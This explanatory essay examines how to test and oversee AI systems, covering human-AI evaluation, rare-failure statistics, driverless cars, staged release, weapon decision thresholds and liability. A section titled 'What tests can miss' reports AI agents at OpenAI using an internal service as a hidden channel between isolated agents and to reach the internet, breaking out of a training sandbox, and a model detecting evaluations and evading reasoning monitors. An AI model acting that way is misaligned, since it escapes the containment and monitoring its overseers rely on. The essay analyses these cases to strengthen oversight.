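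An average can hide the cases where AI makes judgments worse. If the AI improved judgments by 60 per cent in nine cases out of ten and worsened them by 108 per cent in the tenth, the average would still be a 43 per cent improvement. A hospital that saw only the average would probably buy the software without learning that it could lead nurses to miss an emergency they would have recognised unaided. This happened in the study, where the algorithm made misleading predictions on some cases that nurses found easy and led them to get those cases wrong.

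Participants did not reliably recognise when the AI was right or wrong, and the developers do not attribute this to laziness. The finding is consistent with the experiments on automation bias in radiology. However, 97 per cent of the participants were students, the cases were historical, and participants gave ratings of concern rather than making treatment decisions. The developers also have an interest in promoting their method. These limits weaken the estimate of the effect's size more than they weaken the case for testing people and AI together, because testing the algorithm alone could not have revealed the effect.

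AI Frontiers lists three rules that follow from this work. Evaluators should test AI with the people who will use it and report strong, mediocre and poor AI performance separately. They should also avoid relying on patches for each failure they find, because no test finds every failure and a patch can create new ones. The developers would rather use the results to help professionals recognise and recover from errors. They admit that joint testing is slower and more expensive than automated evaluation and requires more expertise.

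Asking users whether a system helps them is easier than measuring its effect, but their answers can be wrong. In a METR study that the developers cite, programmers took 19 per cent longer to finish their tasks with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster.

### Testing the oversight that laws require

Joint testing could also show whether a legally required overseer can do the job. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance with rules such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. An auditor could use a checklist to ask whether overseers have been trained, know about automation bias and have a stop button. Alternatively, researchers could have overseers monitor the system for a set period and measure whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and correctly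 override those outputs.

The checklist is quick to complete, but oversight can pass it and still not work. A hospital could train its doctors, warn them about automation bias and let them override any answer. The doctors might still accept many wrong answers, as the participants in the heart-sound experiment did.

Experiments measure whether oversight works, but Langer and colleagues note that they need specialists and that a result from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often an organisation should repeat them, since a software update or new staff could change the result. Some errors are hard to identify because there is no agreed correct answer, as when the question is whether a decision was fair. One compromise they suggest is to start with a checklist and run an experiment if the checklist's result is unclear.

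A checklist may be too lenient for grave decisions, because it can give a clear result that is wrong. A modest experiment would often be feasible. If overseers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 67 and 89 per cent. That estimate is imprecise, but it would distinguish a useful check from an almost worthless one.

Testers can plant errors, so they need only a few dozen. But overseers will look harder when half the outputs in a test are wrong than they do at work, where errors are rare. The radiologists in the mammography study described earlier also missed fewer cancers when half the cases had cancer. A realistic test should therefore hide its errors among many correct outputs, which makes it longer and more expensive.

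### How many trials a rare failure takes

Finding out how often the machine itself fails can require far more trials. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

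e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, so *pn* = ln 20 ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. This is why, as noted earlier, it takes 3,000 checked outputs to show an error rate below one in 1,000. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million trials takes about 3 million trials without a failure. At one trial a minute, day and night, that would take almost six years. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million.

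The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Three million simulated attacks in the same desert at noon would be little evidence of how the system would perform in a city at night. If developers change the system after a failure, the earlier trials strictly apply only to the old version.

Other industries meet strict targets without testing for this long. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers combine what they know about the parts instead of flying three billion test hours. If three independent backups each fail once in 1,000 uses, all three fail together once in a billion. This method is hard to apply to AI because nobody can divide a large neural network into parts with known failure rates, and three copies of the same model will tend to make the same mistake.

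### Waymo's 270 million miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in 2016. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars were no deadlier than cars driven by people, a test fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles an hour. Showing that driverless cars were somewhat safer would take billions of miles.

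Waymo, the Google sister company that runs driverless taxis, has now covered almost that distance. Fortune's "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

The evidence on injuries is strong because injuries are common enough to count. Kalra and Paddock used a national rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have produced about 200 injuries over the distance Waymo's cars drove. Chance cannot plausibly explain a reduction this large, although Waymo chose the comparison and has an interest in the result.

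The evidence on deaths is weaker. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo was not to blame, but the death should be counted because the national rate also includes deaths that somebody else caused. Counting only that death, the upper bound is about 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human average. Waymo may well be much safer than people in this respect, but 270 million miles are too few to prove it by this method.

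An excellent average can hide a bad response to an unusual situation. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries occurred. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' "Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day" (November 2026).

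Several cars entered the same closure, which suggests that their errors were not independent. When one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next may still stop, but cars with the same software may all make the same mistake. A fault can therefore go unseen for millions of miles and then affect a whole fleet at once.

California's response was sensible because it matched the evidence. The state let Waymo's cars keep running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, and withdrew permission only where they had performed badly.

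### Releasing a system in stages

Much of Waymo's evidence came from carrying passengers, so it was not strictly pre-deployment evidence. If a failure is too rare to find in testing, developers can release a system to a few people under close supervision and expand its use as they gather more evidence.

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to "Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions" (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards, and later checks only a weekly sample.

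If the AI made no serious errors with 100 patients, its error rate would probably be below 3 per cent by the 3/*n* rule. With 500 patients, the bound would fall to 0.6 per cent. These are weak guarantees, because an AI that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have a 90 per cent chance of harming none of the first 100 and a 61 per cent chance of harming none of the first 500. The calculation also assumes that the physician recognises every error, but a physician who sees the AI's choice first may be too ready to agree with it.

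The pilot therefore protects patients mainly through its narrow scope. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits how much harm a wrong choice can do. If the drugs were more dangerous, a few hundred patients would be far too few to justify looser review.

Staged release is hardest to use where Santoro's argument is strongest. A physician can approve 100 acne prescriptions without hurrying, and anyone who gets the wrong cream can stop using it. An army testing a targeting system on its first 100 targets would need people to check each one carefully, and a mistake could kill someone. The army could start with exercises or attacks on unoccupied equipment, but those trials would reveal less about how the system behaves around civilians.

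### What tests can miss

A system may meet conditions that its testers never tried. Manheim and Homewood argue that limits set in advance can replace human supervision only if designers can specify all the relevant scenarios. Designers routinely do this for a fuel-injection pump. When the context changes or the system's range of action is open-ended, Manheim and Homewood consider it impossible to design adequate limits. The Patriot's missile criteria, for example, were too broad for the threat it met in Iraq.

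Designers can restrict a system to the conditions they have tested. Aircraft guidance systems have specified limits for altitude, speed and weather, and infusion pumps have limits on dose and flow. This works well if the system can detect when it has left those conditions and can then stop safely. A car can usually pull over, but a weapon in flight has fewer safe options. An enemy also has good reason to create conditions that nobody tested.

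AI agents are also hard to test because nobody can list everything they might do. In the July incident at OpenAI, the models used an internal service for downloading software components as a message board between agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, according to 日本時事新聞. They also used it to reach the internet. A tester who had checked every intended use of the service could have missed both.

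Limiting what an agent can reach is a better safeguard than trying to predict each bad action, but it can still fail. After July, OpenAI cut its training systems off from the internet with several layers of barriers, which it has its strongest models try to break through. The barriers failed on 20 September, when an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a flaw in the system that translates internet addresses. Automatic monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. Human intervention limited the failure, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two more independent barriers.

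Most troublingly, a model may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz's "GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card" (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which found more signs that the model was detecting evaluations. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings do not prove that the model behaves worse outside tests. But if it did, more tests of the same kind would not help, because the ever lower failure rate given by the 3/*n* rule would apply only to behaviour under test.

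A test can mislead regulators badly if a product behaves differently while being tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the difference by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving, and US regulators made the deception public in 2015. An AI model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

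Testers can make AI evaluations more like ordinary use. OpenAI replays records of real work by Codex, its coding agent, to see how a new model behaves, and it monitors models once staff start using them. Replayed work should be harder to recognise as a test than an artificial scenario, though a capable model may still recognise it. Monitoring real use avoids that problem, but it finds misbehaviour only after it has started.

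### Whether premise 5 survives

Premise 5 is that upstream safeguards do not depend on the conditions that weaken a last-minute check, which are too little time, too much information and rare errors. The premise is right about time, because nobody has to judge a test case in seconds. Too much information is also less of a problem, because testers can choose a manageable sample and study each output closely.

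Rare errors are a problem for testing before deployment as well as for oversight during use. Operators see too few of them to stay alert, and testers may see none. Testers can plant errors to measure how people respond to failures the testers have imagined, but this does not show how often other failures will occur. Testing also depends on how closely the test resembles the situation in which the system will work, which matters less for a person overseeing the system in use.

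One can defend the weaker premise that evidence gathered in advance is better than a hurried check at finding errors that are common enough to appear in tests and look the same there as in use. Many errors meet both conditions, including the misleading predictions in the nurse study. For the rest, the best available method is staged release, which needs people to catch mistakes while the system is already in use. Utah can provide those people for acne prescriptions, but in combat the first stage would depend on the same hurried human check that the evidence was supposed to replace.

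## Setting the balance between errors in the design

Tests can measure how often a system raises false alarms and how often it misses real threats, but people have to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. Santoro wants officials to make that decision before anyone uses the system, instead of leaving it to whoever is on duty.

### The decision threshold

Suppose a system estimates the probability *p* that a threat is real, and must then act or hold back. If it acts and there is no threat, the cost is *C*(false alarm). If it holds back and the threat is real, the cost is *C*(miss). Acting is better when its expected cost is lower:

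(1 − *p*) × *C*(false alarm) < *p* × *C*(miss)

Rearranging this gives the decision threshold, the probability above which the system should act:

*p* > *C*(false alarm) / [*C*(false alarm) + *C*(miss)]

If a wrongful strike is 20 times as bad as a missed threat, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95 per cent. If a missed threat is 20 times as bad as a wrongful strike, it is 1/21, or about 5 per cent. A ship's missile defences may need a low threshold, because a missed threat can sink the ship and a false alarm usually just wastes ammunition. For the Patriot crews in Iraq, a false alarm could also kill a friendly pilot.

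A well-chosen threshold does not help if the system's estimate is wrong. With a threshold of 95 per cent, the system would strike a van that it rated 96 per cent likely to be a threat. If only 80 per cent of vans with that rating were real threats, the expected harm, counting a missed threat as 1, would be 4 for each strike and 0.8 for holding back.

People who make such decisions also apply a threshold, though they rarely state it. A soldier who fires when 60 per cent sure of a threat in effect treats a wrongful strike as 1.5 times as bad as a missed threat. The same soldier may demand far more certainty on a calmer day.

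Even judges applying the same formal standard can weigh errors differently. In 1982, the legal scholar C. M. A. McCauliff published a survey that asked US federal judges what probability of guilt "beyond a reasonable doubt" requires. Their answers averaged about 90 per cent, but some judges accepted 75 per cent or less and others demanded certainty. A judge who sets the threshold at 75 per cent treats a wrongful conviction as three times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and one who sets it at 95 per cent treats it as 19 times as bad.

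Judges' decisions vary too. Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found in 2007 that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 88 per cent of Colombian applicants, while another in the same court granted it to 5 per cent. The judges may have interpreted the evidence differently as well as requiring different amounts of it. Neither had to decide in seconds, so the study does not show how time pressure affects the amount of evidence a person requires.

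### The white van

Santoro's main example concerns a patrol or drone crew in a combat zone. Intelligence has linked a reported threat to a white van, and little else is known. His argument in the Modern War Institute article runs as follows:

1. White vans are common, so seeing one is weak evidence of a threat.
2. Operators therefore look for other cues, such as how the van moves, the time of day, how close it is to known threats and whether it behaves unlike local traffic.
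3. If these cues are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model.
4. If they are not, the operator is relying on intuition under stress and fatigue, which is a poor basis for killing someone.
5. A person and a model both have to trade missed threats against wrongful strikes.
6. How much of each to accept is a matter of doctrine, rules of engagement, and legal and political accountability, which individuals cannot settle consistently under time pressure.
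7. Officials should therefore set the balance in advance, in the design of the system.

The case for setting the balance between errors in advance does not depend on whether a model can read the cues, because an army could also tell its soldiers how certain they must be before firing. A more doubtful claim is that cues are either systematic enough for a model to read or too unreliable for a person to use.

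To build a model, engineers also need examples of vans whose contents they know, in addition to a list of cues. Soldiers learn what a van is carrying if they search it, or perhaps if they destroy it, but usually not if they let it pass. The data would therefore come mostly from vans that soldiers already found suspicious, and the model could learn their prejudices along with their skill.

The 2021 drone strike in Kabul resembled Santoro's example, and the operators had plenty of cues but misread them. A model using the same cues could have repeated the mistake with other drivers. But writing the cues down would have let someone count how many ordinary drivers matched them. In a city where hardly any cars carry bombs, a pattern that fits even one innocent driver in 100 will mostly pick out innocent people.

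### Which neighbourhood bears the errors

Santoro's police dispatch system ranks calls by predicted risk, so its designers decide which communities will bear its errors. Suppose the police receive 1,000 calls from each of two neighbourhoods, and 200 of the calls from Northside and 100 of those from Southside are serious. In both neighbourhoods, the system flags 80 per cent of the serious calls, and half of its flags are correct.

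| | Serious calls flagged | Harmless calls flagged | Share of harmless calls flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northside | 160 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 20% |
| Southside | 80 of 100 | 80 of 900 | 9% |

A flag is equally reliable in both neighbourhoods, but a harmless call from Northside is more than twice as likely to bring a patrol as one from the other neighbourhood. Raising the threshold in Northside would reduce those patrols but leave more of its serious calls unanswered. Alexandra Chouldechova, who helped study the Allegheny County hotline, proved in 2016 that when the rate of serious cases differs between groups, an imperfect system cannot have equally reliable flags, equal false-alarm rates and equal miss rates at the same time, however well it is tuned.

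The choice between these kinds of fairness is political, and a dispatcher cannot make it one call at a time. Overriding a recommendation may also take a patrol away from another neighbourhood. Santoro wants designers to examine the training data for historical bias, model the effects on each community and decide how to weigh efficiency, fairness and harm reduction. If police recorded more serious incidents in Northside partly because they patrolled it more, the figure of 200 is inflated and no threshold will correct it.

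However, in Santoro's example the bias becomes apparent only after a series of incidents, when the system is already in use. Good design would therefore still depend on people who watch the results and have the power to change the system.

### Cues that nobody can write down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experts decide, describes a fire lieutenant who ordered his crew out of a house shortly before the floor collapsed. The lieutenant credited a sixth sense, but when Klein questioned him, he recalled that the living room had been too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire. The main fire was in the basement.

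This objection is strong against handwritten rules but weaker against machine learning, which can find patterns in examples without anyone describing them. Daniel Kahneman and Klein argued in 2009 that expert intuition is trustworthy only where the environment has stable regularities and people get enough practice and feedback to learn them. A model needs much the same conditions. Soldiers who seldom find out what was in the vans they suspected are unlikely to develop good intuition about them, which supports Santoro.

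A model also needs the right sensors. The lieutenant noticed the heat on his skin and the lack of noise, but a system with only a camera would have detected neither.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, gives a harder example in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). A weapon might fail to distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender from one about to shoulder it. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently or move towards the enemy for help. The ICRC concludes that only humans can reliably assess such situations, but gives no figures on how well they do. Its argument is most convincing for weapons that identify targets by simple profiles of shape, heat or movement. A system that can interpret a whole scene might do better, but an army would have to show this before relying on it.

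### New situations and outside information

Santoro replies to the problem of novelty by arguing that the operator, like the model, will fail in a new situation. This argument is less convincing when the operator has outside information, as the Allegheny hotline staff did.

The threshold formula shows how little outside information a person may need to change the decision. Suppose the system is 97 per cent sure that a van is a threat, or odds of about 32 to 1. The threshold for a strike is 20/21, or odds of 20 to 1. If a soldier sees something that is only 1.6 times as likely with a harmless van as with a dangerous one, the odds fall to the threshold. A child might be five times as likely to climb out of a harmless van as out of a dangerous one. Seeing this would lower the odds to about 6.5 to 1, or 87 per cent, which is too low to justify a strike.

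This is a reason to let soldiers report what they see to a system that takes their reports into account. A simple veto uses the same information more crudely, because the soldier alone must decide how much one observation should count against all the information the system has. A veto may still be better than nothing when there is no time to enter a report.

### Opponents who adapt

An enemy who learns that white vans attract attention can use grey ones, or send harmless white vans to provoke a strike on civilians. The ICRC warns that opponents may tamper with an AI system's data or exploit its weaknesses. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test in which US Marines trained a system to detect them and then tried to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded, including two who somersaulted, one who dressed as a fir tree and two who moved under a cardboard box that a human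 guard would surely have noticed.

People can be fooled as well, and an army that sets the balance in advance can still change the cues. Its engineers can update the model that estimates the probability while keeping the same threshold. But updating and testing the model takes time, and until the new version is reliable, a guard who has noticed the trick may be the only defence.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) treats vulnerability to such deception as a problem for designers rather than operators. The advocacy group wants Congress to require proof of robustness and a record of known failure modes before the military awards a contract. These requirements would help against tricks that testers had thought of.

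### The same mistake everywhere

A wrong setting in shared software can repeat one mistake in every military unit, just as it can across a fleet of driverless cars. Uber's self-driving test cars had such a setting. Its engineers worried about false alarms, so they made the software wait one second before emergency braking while it rechecked the hazard or the safety driver took over.

In March 2018, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but had not classified her as a pedestrian. It recognised the emergency with only 1.2 seconds left, and the delay used up most of that time. Braking immediately might not have prevented the collision, but it would have slowed the car. The engineers had set the balance between errors in advance, as Santoro recommends,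 but they had set it badly and relied on a last-minute human check to make up for it.

A shared setting is at least easier to correct. Uber removed the delay from its software after the crash, whereas nobody can reset the private thresholds of 500 soldiers. This advantage is large when people discover errors quickly and each one does limited harm, but small in a fast bombing campaign.

### What the law of armed conflict requires

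The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians. The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Attackers must also take all feasible precautions to verify the target and limit civilian harm. The ICRC (2026) holds that these rules "presuppose context-specific human judgement".

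The simple threshold formula cannot express proportionality, because it assumes that a correct strike does no harm. Let *H* be the harm that a strike on a real threat does to bystanders. The threshold becomes

*p* > *C*(false alarm) / [*C*(false alarm) + *C*(miss) − *H*]

If a wrongful strike is weighted at 20 and a missed threat at 1, an *H* of 0.5 raises the threshold from 95 to 98 per cent. If *H* is 1 or more, the system should not strike even if the van is certain to be carrying explosives. *H* may be near zero on an empty road and very high beside a market. The military advantage also varies between strikes, so a single threshold for all of them would be wrong. A designer could have the system estimate both each time, but the ICRC holds that such legal judgments depend on context and values that nobody can fully reduce to numbers.

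The ICRC gives an example similar to the white van, a utility truck that enemy soldiers have taken over. A weapon programmed to attack such trucks could easily hit a similar one carrying fleeing civilians. A civilian vehicle that an army borrows to move troops is also a lawful target only while it serves that purpose, so an assessment may be wrong a few hours after it is made.

The ICRC accepts that people have to make much of the judgment in advance. Whoever activates an autonomous weapon must be satisfied that every strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area of operation and for as long as it is active. The ICRC considers this possible only under strict limits.

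But the ICRC also holds that instructions issued in advance are not enough, because attackers must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. A weapon's speed does not excuse its user from this duty. If a slower weapon would leave time to intervene and spare civilians, the law may require the attacker to choose it. On this reading, a commander is sometimes responsible for creating the shortage of time that Santoro mostly treats as a fact of combat.

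Santoro replies that doctrine, rules of engagement and the law already balance risks in advance, and that AI systems "formalize" this process. This is true of the general rules, but a commander still has to apply them to a particular attack. His proposal could fit the ICRC's position if a commander who knew the area set the limits for each mission and someone could still call the mission off, but not if a manufacturer set one threshold for every mission.

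The ICRC's 2025 paper covers autonomous weapons but not systems that only advise people. In a separate submission to the UN, the ICRC accepts that advisory systems may reduce harm to civilians if they are well designed and properly used, provided humans still determine whether an attack is lawful. The ICRC's interpretations are influential but do not bind states.

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts reached consensus on possible elements of an agreement. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting, records the chair's summary. The elements include human judgment and control to ensure weapons comply with the law, and measures to ensure people can understand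 a weapon's effects.

Governments disagree about what this requires. Russia said at the meeting that each state should choose its own form of human control and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced the meeting to make major changes at the last minute and delete important paragraphs. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey says the text does not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

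Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed negotiations on binding rules. That effort failed on 21 November, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Decisions under the convention require consensus, and the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia had rejected the word "negotiate". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. A treaty is therefore unlikely to soon settle how far limits set in advance can replace judgment during an attack.

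### Who may set the costs

Political leaders have set thresholds for lethal force before, usually in words. In 2013, President Obama's policy for strikes outside active war zones required "near certainty" that no civilians would be killed or injured. The government published a redacted version of the policy in 2016 after the American Civil Liberties Union sued for it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders needed approval from Washington for strikes they expected to kill about 30 or more civilians. That rule determined who had to take responsibility for the decision, not whether a strike was acceptable.

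A number set in advance can also make killing easier. Yuval Abraham's sources said that early in the Gaza war the Israeli military allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a junior militant whom Lavender had marked. The military says its procedures require an individual assessment of expected civilian harm for each target. If the sources are right, this general allowance had largely replaced the proportionality judgment that the law requires.

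Officials who answer to the public should set the weight given to each kind of error, because engineers have no authority to decide how many missed threats a civilian's life is worth. For a police dispatch system, a city council could debate the balance in public and publish false-alarm and miss rates for each neighbourhood. An army has more reason for secrecy, but it could publish how certain it must be before a strike while keeping secret the cues that raise its estimate. An opponent gains much less from learning that the threshold is 95 per cent than from learning the cues. A legislative committee with access to classified records could then check whether the military applies its announced threshold.

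### Referring doubtful cases to people

A system that has to choose between acting and holding back can also refer the case to a person. The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for this in 1970. The system should refer a case when the loss from a referral is smaller than the expected loss from either acting or holding back.

The loss from a referral includes the delay, the reviewer's time and the harm from the reviewer's own mistakes. The table shows what the system should do at different values of this loss, if a wrongful strike counts as a loss of 20 and a missed threat as a loss of 1.

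| Cost of a referral | Hold back | Refer to a person | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 10% | 10% to 99.5% | above 99.5% |
| 0.3 | below 30% | 30% to 98.5% | above 98.5% |
| 0.8 | below 80% | 80% to 96% | above 96% |
| 1 or more | below 95% | never | above 95% |

When a person has time and good information, the system should refer nearly every serious case. It should refer fewer as hurry makes the reviewer less reliable. The rule therefore matches Santoro's view of the most rushed decisions and his critics' view of slower ones.

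Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every referral, but people are better at some cases than others. In 2018, David Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, in which a system learns from past human decisions which cases a person is likely to handle better. Such a system might keep a case despite only 70 per cent confidence in its answer if people do no better than chance on similar cases, and refer one despite 90 per cent confidence if people almost always get similar cases right.

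Most evidence that this works comes from medicine. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) tested a deferral system called CoDoC on past mammograms from a British screening programme. Compared with the usual two readers and an arbitrator, it would have cut false alarms by 25 per cent without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66 per cent. But the radiologists had made their decisions before the system existed, so the researchers assumed they would decide the same way if they saw only the referred cases.

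Veronica Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported on a Swedish trial of a related arrangement, in which researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI-supported group, one radiologist read most of the mammograms and two read those that the AI rated as high-risk. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in this group, compared with 5.0 in the other. They also did 44 per cent less reading work, with a similar rate of false alarms. A person still read every image, and the AI also marked suspicious areas, so the benefit did not come from the allocation of cases alone.

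How a system refers a case also affects how accurately people judge it. Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge wildlife photographs that an AI had referred to them. Telling people that the AI had deferred improved their accuracy, unless they also saw its prediction. Showing the prediction may have led them to follow it in cases where it was more likely to be wrong.

Referral cannot catch errors that the system makes with confidence, which might happen if the system relied on a false database entry like the one for the school in Minab. The system also needs a default action while a case waits for a person. Holding fire is a reasonable default when the target is a parked van, but not when it is an incoming missile.

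### Limits on what the system may do

A hard limit forbids an action no matter how confident the system is, so it still protects people when the system's estimate is wrong. In a working paper for the September talks, the ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting others to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. It also proposed limiting how long a weapon operates, the area it covers and the number of strikes it makes, and allowing its use only where no civilians are present.

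Human Rights Watch (2026) also urged states to keep the draft UN text's requirements that only a human be able to change a weapon's targets or mission and that people be able to deactivate it.

A cap on the number of strikes partly addresses the problem of one mistake repeated everywhere. If a weapon must stop after three strikes until a person has checked the results, a bad threshold can cause at most three wrongful strikes per activation. Financial regulators use the same idea. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight Capital lacked adequate controls to stop its system from sending orders beyond preset financial limits. A working cap could have stopped the firm's losses long before its staff found the fault.

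An enemy can exploit limits on what autonomous weapons may attack. If the weapons may never attack civilian trucks, soldiers have a reason to travel in those trucks, and the opposing army would need other weapons to stop them. A limit also fails if the system misidentifies a target. The Patriot that shot down the British Tornado was attacking what its software had classified as a missile, which would have been a permitted target under the ICRC's rule.

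The ICRC regards landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. A mine's designer decides how much weight will set it off, and nobody judges each case after that. In 1996, states tightened the rules on fencing and monitoring minefields and on how long mines could remain active. Most decided this was not enough for mines that a person can set off, and agreed to ban them in 1997. Anti-vehicle mines remain legal, although a bus can set one off.

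## Who is liable when the system fails

Liability, the legal duty to compensate victims or face punishment, can give companies and governments more reason to pay for testing and careful design, but only if it applies to the people who could have made the system safer. After an accident, often only the person at the controls is blamed.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can protect an automated system by taking the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

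One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew misunderstood what the aircraft was doing. Airbus already knew that the tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Certification rules also encourage people to blame the pilot. Under these rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failed handover can only count as the pilot's failure.

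Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and journalists blamed the computer. The technicians had no way to learn of the fault from the machine, and by the time the public heard about it, investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer after months of inquiry. Elish expects people to blame operators mainly when an accident gets wide publicity at once and the operators seem to have had a chance to act.

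### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber's fatal test drive in March 2018 met both conditions. The car's software was slow to recognise Elaine Herzberg as a hazard and then delayed emergency braking for a second. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that recognition was slow because the software kept changing its classification of Herzberg between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each change it dropped the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

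The software gave the safety driver no alert when the one-second delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually. In this crash, the alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had looked down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. Her phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. Her lawyers later said the show was playing on the passenger seat while she read work messages on a second phone, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*.

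The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and judged that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. The company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, and it rarely checked recordings from the cameras that could show whether drivers were paying attention.

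Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county, where Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" in a letter that gave no reasons. Prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

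Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because she could have prevented the death by doing her job. But Uber had designed a job in which people predictably stop paying attention, and had then removed the second driver and the backup brakes that might have compensated for their inattention. By the time the NTSB reported in 2019, Uber had put a second person back in each car, begun monitoring drivers' attention in real time, and made Volvo's braking available again. It made those changes years before Vasquez's conviction, so her punishment cannot have prompted them.

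### How an overseer can shield a company

A company may want a human overseer partly for legal reasons. Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, notes that a human in the loop may be there to make the system work, to catch its errors or to absorb liability for its maker. Manufacturers have long defended themselves by pointing to the user's mistakes, and a user who must also supervise the system can make many more of them.

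Tschider's main example is Tesla. Its manuals told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times and never to rely on Autosteer, its automatic steering, to choose a path. Its warranty and liability terms referred to those instructions. A driver who bought a car partly because it could steer itself therefore accepted responsibility whenever it steered badly, without knowing when that was likely.

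Terms that shift liability to drivers can weaken a company's reason to fix a known fault. Suppose a fault does $10 million of harm a year and a repair would cost $4 million a year. A company that pays for all the harm will make the repair. If courts put two thirds of the blame on drivers, the repair saves the company only $3.3 million, so leaving the fault in place is cheaper.

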